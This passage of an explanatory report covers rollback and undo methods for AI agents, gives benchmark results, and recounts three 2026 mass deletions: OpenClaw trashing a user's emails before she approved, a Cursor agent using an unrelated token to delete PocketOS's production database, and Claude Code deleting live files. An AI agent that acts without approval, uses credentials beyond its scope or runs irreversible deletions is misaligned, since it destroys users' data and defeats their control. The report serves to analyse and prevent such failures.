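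The small number of discarded steps results largely from the test's design. Each task began with eight harmless or reversible steps. The change came right after the first compensable or irreversible action and always contradicted it, so the rule had about one step to discard, while a restart had to discard them all. The count for restarts is also unclear, because in one example the paper describes nine steps before the change but lists 17 as discarded.

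A harder test used a simulation with a scripted stand-in for the language model. When the change arrived after all the compensable and irreversible actions, the rule discarded 2.10 steps on average, while a restart discarded 7.67. The rule's advantage was less than fourfold, compared with almost fifteenfold in the main test.

How much the rule improved on carrying on depended on the type of change. When the user tightened a requirement, for example by setting a budget limit, the rule scored 2.72 and carrying on scored 1.92. When the user added something, such as another group of guests, the rule scored 3.60 and carrying on scored 3.63. An addition usually leaves the earlier steps valid, so undoing them gains little.

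Another breakdown in the paper casts doubt on the size of this benefit. It groups the runs by the share of harmless and reversible tools, and carrying on scores 3.70, 2.78, 2.96 and 2.92 in the four groups. These scores can't average 2.78, the overall figure, if the groups are of similar size. In this breakdown the rule beat carrying on in one group, lost in another and tied in two. One tie, at 3.70, was in the group where every tool was harmless or reversible, because the rule then has nothing to search for and does the same as carrying on. A restart scored 3.93.

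The results were worse with Claude Haiku 4.5, over 60 runs per method. The rule scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the change (2.08), and a restart scored 2.48. Zhai and colleagues suggest that a weaker agent struggles to make a coherent new plan after a rollback.

### Cancellation deadlines and other delays

The theory leaves out the time an agent has already spent because no rollback can recover it. But the passing of time can by itself change an action's class. Suppose the hall allows free cancellation until noon and keeps the full price afterwards. The user's message arrives at 11:58, when the agent has three minutes left in its current step. By the time the software reads the message, cancelling would mean losing the full price.

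The timing condition from the first section applies here too. The agent must finish the current step, check the earlier actions and send the cancellation before the deadline. An agent that took the deadline into account could stop the current step, or cancel the hall before making any new plan. The earliest-conflict rule doesn't favor acting sooner, because its costs don't depend on when the compensation happens.

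StreamBench couldn't reveal such problems because all its tools were simulated. Zhai and colleagues leave tests with live services to future work. Those tests would also show how often a real cancellation fails or goes unanswered.

### Interrupting an agent on the web

*When Users Change Their Mind* tested interruptions on working copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a forum. The researchers rewrote 165 existing tasks so that the first request was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive. A later message added, revised or retracted a detail. It arrived 60% of the way through the sequence of actions that the agent had taken when given only the first request.

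The next table shows how many of the 165 tasks the strongest and weakest of the six models completed, with and without the message. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.5, dates from 2025.

| Message | Claude Opus 4.5, with | without | Mistral Large 3, with | without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a detail | 91 | 22 | 36 | 14 |
| Revises a detail | 89 | 4 | 29 | 4 |
| Retracts a detail | 85 | 50 | 32 | 21 |

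Opus did about equally well on all three types when it received the message, but the results differed widely in the runs without it. An agent working from a wrong detail almost never reached the right answer by luck. An agent working from an unnecessary detail often did, even though the researchers had required every message to change the right answer. Either the agent overlooked the extra detail or, in some tasks, the detail didn't change the right answer.

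An agent can read a new request and still fail to update what it has already done. In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University and had already entered downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point. The user then asked it to start from Randyland, a museum in the city. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and had the site recalculate the routes.

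Most successful runs finished within about ten actions of the message. Further messages usually helped, because each supplied information the agent needed. In a separate test that mixed the three types, Opus completed 21% of tasks after one message and 42% after three. DeepSeek-V3.1's completion rate fell from 21.2% after the second message to 20.6% after the third. The researchers also varied the timing of the interruption, but their table repeats identical rows for different models, so it is hard to say whether late messages are worse.

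The interruptions never invalidated earlier progress, so the study measures whether agents take in new information but provides little evidence about whether they can repair what they have done.

### When the agent asks to go back

An agent may return to an earlier point because of a user's message or because it finds that its own actions have failed. Before a rollback, it has to save what it learned from the failed attempt, or it may repeat the mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restores the environment and the agent's working record but keeps the lesson.

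The agent has a tool for requesting a rollback, which takes a reason and changes nothing by itself. The request triggers a review by another call to the same language model. Reviews also take place on a schedule, in case the agent hasn't noticed that it is stuck. If the reviewer decides to continue, it sets an urgency u between 0 and 1, and the next scheduled review follows after

L_min + (1 − u) × (L_max − L_min)

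steps. With the default limits of 4 and 8, an urgency of 0.5 gives six steps.

If the reviewer approves a rollback, the software first narrows the search to the part of the run where the problem probably arose. It then picks the latest saved point in that part at which the obstacle is absent. This resembles the earliest-conflict rule, since both are meant to keep as much completed work as possible.

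Choosing what the agent should remember takes more care. Suppose it found a key in a drawer, took it and later got stuck. If it is rolled back to before it opened the drawer, it benefits from remembering where the key is, but it no longer has the key. The method therefore stores facts about the environment, the routes tried and the reason for the last failure. It leaves out the agent's current situation, which comes from the restored record.

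Yu and colleagues compared the full method with versions that lacked one part, using DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The full method completed 76.75% of tasks. The version that only kept the lesson completed 70.48%, and the version that only restored the environment completed 69.37%. An agent with no recovery method completed 67.89%, so either part alone helped only a little.

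The agent's own judgement about when to go back was useful but incomplete. It completed 73.43% of tasks when reviews happened only at its request. More reviewing wasn't always better, since adding reviews at fixed intervals led to more rollbacks than the full method and a success rate of only 69.00%. On average, the full method rolled back 0.92 times per task and made about ten extra calls to the language model.

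Across three benchmarks and three models, the method had the highest success rate in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, on a test of general tool use, a method that only kept lessons did slightly better. All these tests took place in environments that software could restore. The method can put back a file the agent has changed, but the experiments don't show whether it would help after a hall has charged a deposit.

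### Whether anyone can classify actions in advance

Both a rollback rule and a cautious agent depend on advance information about which actions can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tried to classify 536 tools on this basis, drawn from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Their five classes resemble the four above, with an extra one for effects that only a person or an outside process can repair.

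An action counts as restorable only if it meets three conditions: the software has a full record of the earlier state, the agent can write that state back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The last condition excludes a public post that the agent deletes a minute later, even though the page then looks the same as before.

The draft labels mark 115 of the 536 tools (about 21%) as irreversible, compared with 0.8% of the actual tool calls in Anthropic's study. The two studies define the term differently, but part of the gap is presumably because agents use harmless tools much more often than dangerous ones. A count of the available tools is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will do.

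The labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system and settled on a class for 148 tools. Only 75 of these classes matched the draft labels, while 67 were more cautious and six were less cautious. Waghmare and Sufi stress that this was not an independent check, and that many differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could repair it. Developers can also attach their own safety hints to a tool, though these hints cannot mark an action as compensable. When translated into the five classes, the hints differed from the draft labels for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared.

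Experiments with real undo commands suggest why agreement is difficult, since a tool's name isn't enough to determine which class applies. In Git, a program that tracks versions of files, the documented way to undo a commit normally restored everything the researchers measured. But if the commit completed a merge of two versions, the same command lost the information that a merge had been under way. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and all three lost text in a richer editor.

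A more general problem is that undoing an agent's action can also undo later changes by other people. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work. A method that merged the changes kept the colleague's paragraph, but when both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged and the conflict unresolved. A database test had a similar result. The agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table returned the database to its exact original state but destroyed the new row.

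The formal definition of a reversible action has a weakness when a task is half done. Doing an action a and then its inverse a⁻¹ restores the world only if nothing relevant happens in between. In a half-finished task, something relevant often has happened, because the agent has taken further steps and other people may have too. An action that was reversible when the agent took it can therefore be irreversible by the time the user changes the request.

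The classifier treats any unknown tool as irreversible, which is the safest assumption. But caution also leads to interruptions. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs that involved no attack, a guard based on the classes would have requested approval about 1.6 times per run. A rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have requested it almost as often.

### How many systems can roll back

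Few published systems have any form of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found rollback mechanisms in only 27 of them. None reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it required. The survey isn't a complete count, and it covers research papers, so it doesn't show what commercial products can do. But the low number is more striking because the researchers searched specifically for work on recovery and control.

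The 27 also differ in what they can do. Some can restore a fact in the agent's memory, and others can compensate for a partly finished series of steps. The rarest ability, according to Ding and colleagues, is undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment or a deletion. This requires the agent to record, when it acts, how to reverse the action and which information led to it. If there is no such record or saved copy, the only option left is to stop the deletion partway, and in one of the incidents in the next section the agent kept deleting after its user told it to stop.

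## Three mass deletions by AI agents in 2026

The rollback experiments in the previous section took place where software could restore almost everything. In 2026, users reported that agents had deleted real emails, a company's database and most of a working project without being asked to.

### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, had used it for weeks on a small test inbox. She then gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. On 23 February she posted that it had started deleting emails anyway, and that she had to run to her Mac mini because she couldn't stop it from her phone.

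The programmer Simon Willison quotes Yue's explanation on his blog, in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026). She wrote that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that her instruction got lost in the process. In compaction, the software replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Losing the instruction this way would explain why the same routine had worked on a small inbox, but Yue didn't show the summary, so this remains her own diagnosis.

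Her screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile the agent issued commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list, and to continue until all the old mail was gone.

It is unclear how many emails Yue lost. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary, puts the number at hundreds, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete them. Mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while, so she may have been able to restore some or all of them. PC Gamer (2026) wondered whether the story was true, since Yue never tried the single word "stop".

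### Why the stop messages failed

No log from Yue's computer is available to show what happened to her messages. But OpenClaw's code and documentation show how the program normally handled messages that arrived during a run, and that behavior fits her account well.

OpenClaw first checked whether a message was a stop command. *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a later change to the code, shows that until then the program recognised only "/stop" and the single words stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The message could contain nothing else. None of Yue's messages matched, and "STOP OPENCLAW" failed because of its second word. PC Gamer quoted a reply to Yue saying that a plain "stop" would have worked, and the code supports this.

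Any other message was treated as conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), dated 3 January, OpenClaw by default collected messages that arrived during a run and delivered them together when the run ended. The 16 January version, copied by a related project as OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), has the same default. Yue's version and settings are unknown, but if she was using this default, the model received none of her orders while it was deleting, and saying that it ignored them would be misleading.

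Yue had noticed the error by 6:00 and decided to stop the agent by 6:01. The problem for the timing condition was how long her correction needed to take effect, because under the default setting her messages would have waited for the deletion to finish. Stopping the program at the computer took longer than typing a message, but it worked, and it could still save some of the mail because each email had its own point of no return.

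OpenClaw's developers soon added 14 stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". Their tests still treated "do not do that" as an ordinary message, but the late-February release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) also list it as a stop command. The notes don't mention Yue, but their wording makes a connection likely.

Even with a longer list, the user has to type a listed phrase, and "stop deleting my emails" isn't one. OpenClaw has also changed the default for other messages. According to its current documentation, *Command queue*, the model now receives them during a run, before its next decision. Tools that are already running finish first, so a script that deletes emails in a loop could still finish. Users can choose a mode in which any new message aborts the run. Even then, they may have to stop background processes separately, since OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks,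 and stopping a run* tells users to ask the agent to kill them.

### One call that deleted a company's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, which its customers were using. The company's founder described the incident the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

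The agent had been working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume (the storage that holds a database) at the hosting provider Railway. It looked for an access token, a key that lets a program give commands, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command, and Crane said the database was gone in nine seconds.

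The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The latest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

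In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the main facts and explains that a volume deleted through Railway's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the same command sent by a program took effect at once. This difference had already affected another customer eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, an employee explained that the delay applied only to the website.

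Reports conflict on whether PocketOS recovered all its data. Techzine reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the last few months of data, which matches Crane's post. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway had recovered the database and that PocketOS had all its data again. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery, so the later version is probably right, although the claim that nothing was missing comes from Railway. Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, and according to Abdelwahab, the command had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

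The data was therefore recoverable all along, but Crane didn't know this during the first day, and apparently neither did the staff he contacted. Recovering it later couldn't undo the disruption on Saturday.

Nobody had a realistic chance to correct the call after the agent had sent it. A person would have had nine seconds to notice the command, realise that the volume held production data and cancel the deletion, and Railway offered no way to cancel it. There was a better opportunity earlier, when the agent started searching unrelated files for a token. A monitor that stopped it then would have prevented the loss, but neither account gives the length of the search.

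A 48-hour delay would have left plenty of time to stop the deletion, because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

### What a confession can show

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this as an admission. Some of the reply is useful because it can be checked against a record of the agent's actions, which would show whether the agent had read Railway's documentation or asked for permission. But the record wouldn't show what caused the agent to decide to delete the volume.

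The model wrote its explanation after the deletion, in answer to a question about something that had clearly gone wrong. Its instructions and the harmful command gave it enough material for a convincing confession. It may have considered the rules and wrongly concluded that this deletion was safe, or the rules may have had no influence on its choice. It could have written the same confession in either case, but clearer rules might help only in the first.

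The rule that the agent quoted gives a further reason to doubt its confession. The rule prohibits destructive git commands unless the user asks for them, but the agent had deleted a storage volume through Railway, not git. Applying the rule to this case is sensible, but the confession doesn't show that the model made that connection before it acted.

Reasoning recorded before the command would be better evidence, though it might also be incomplete. A stronger test would be to repeat the situation many times with one detail changed, such as a clear label on the production volume or a rule that covers all deletions. If the agent then deleted the volume less often, that would be evidence about the cause. Crane's post doesn't describe such a test.

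### The Claude Code allegation

In September a developer claimed on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. He later deleted the post. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the claim on 25 September, and Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) still relied on the Reddit account on 6 October. Both articles repeat the developer's claim, so their agreement is not independent evidence for it.

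According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked for eleven repairs to software that analysed stock-options data. The agent was to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. For the last, it had to rebuild a test folder containing 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that lead to another location, in this case the live files.

Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* adds that the agent wrote its own cleanup script, which was supposed to avoid following symbolic links. Junctions work similarly but are a different type of link, so the script followed them. It deleted 55,550 files, only 7,332 of which belonged to the old test copy. It also deleted the data Git needed to restore earlier versions. The agent then told the developer that it had broken something. He could check this by looking at his files, unlike an explanation of the agent's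 motives.

The mechanism is plausible and the numbers are consistent, but this does not prove that the event happened as described. The limits of Claude Code's undo feature are better established. According to the official documentation, cited in Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*, the feature can undo changes made with the agent's file-editing tools but cannot restore files deleted by shell commands.

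If the account is accurate, the agent probably couldn't have noticed the error sooner, because it was waiting for its script to finish. A person might have, but only by watching closely, since the script was deleting about 540 files a second. During a ten-second delay, the script would have deleted about 5,400 files.

An automatic limit would have stopped the script sooner. At that average speed, the script reached 7,332 deletions, the number it should have made, after about 14 seconds. Stopping it there would have saved at least 40,886 of the 48,218 live files, regardless of the order of deletion. The limit would have had to come from a separate count of the test files, because a count that also followed the junctions would have included the live ones. Checking each file's real location before deleting it would have saved all the live files.

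Another case from 2026 shows that a manual stop may achieve little. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how the developer Sebastien Guillemot had Claude write a cleanup script. A test correctly identified his home directory as too dangerous to delete, but the test's cleanup step reused the same variable name and so deleted the directory. Guillemot stopped the process too late, but he later recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and other sources.

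### Comparing the remedies

The table gives an assessment of what each remedy could have achieved, assuming that the users' accounts are accurate.

| Remedy | OpenClaw | PocketOS | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | Emails recoverable from the trash | 48 hours to cancel | Files recoverable if the script had to use a trash folder |
| Separate backup | Could restore lost emails | Restored the database | Could restore files up to the last copy |
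| Limited permissions | Read-only access would allow suggestions but no deletions | A token for domains only could not delete a volume | Access limited to the test files would protect the live ones |
| Stopping the process | Saves the emails not yet deleted | Too late once the call is sent | Saves the remaining files if someone notices |

Limited permissions are the only remedy in the table that could have prevented all three deletions. They also don't depend on the model remembering or following an instruction, such as Yue's order to wait, which compaction may have removed. But many useful agents need to delete things, and users may not know what they have allowed. Crane complained that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, limited to a workspace, a project or an environment such as staging, but conceded that the website didn't make the choice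 clear. Crane also wanted tokens limited to one kind of operation, which none of these are.

Delayed deletion allows the agent to make the mistake but gives people time to notice it. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to commands from programs as well as from its website, and also delays deleting backups. The delay doesn't protect data that an agent deletes from inside a database while leaving the volume in place. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data this way asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS received and was told that these were "two very different scenarios".

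Separate backups can help there. Railway offers an option that continuously archives a database's changes to separate storage, so a customer can restore it to a chosen moment. This protects the data only if the token that lets the agent delete the database can't also delete that storage. Crane also proposed that a person should have to confirm any destructive command through a channel the agent can't use, such as a text message. At PocketOS, this would have let a person refuse the call before it ran.
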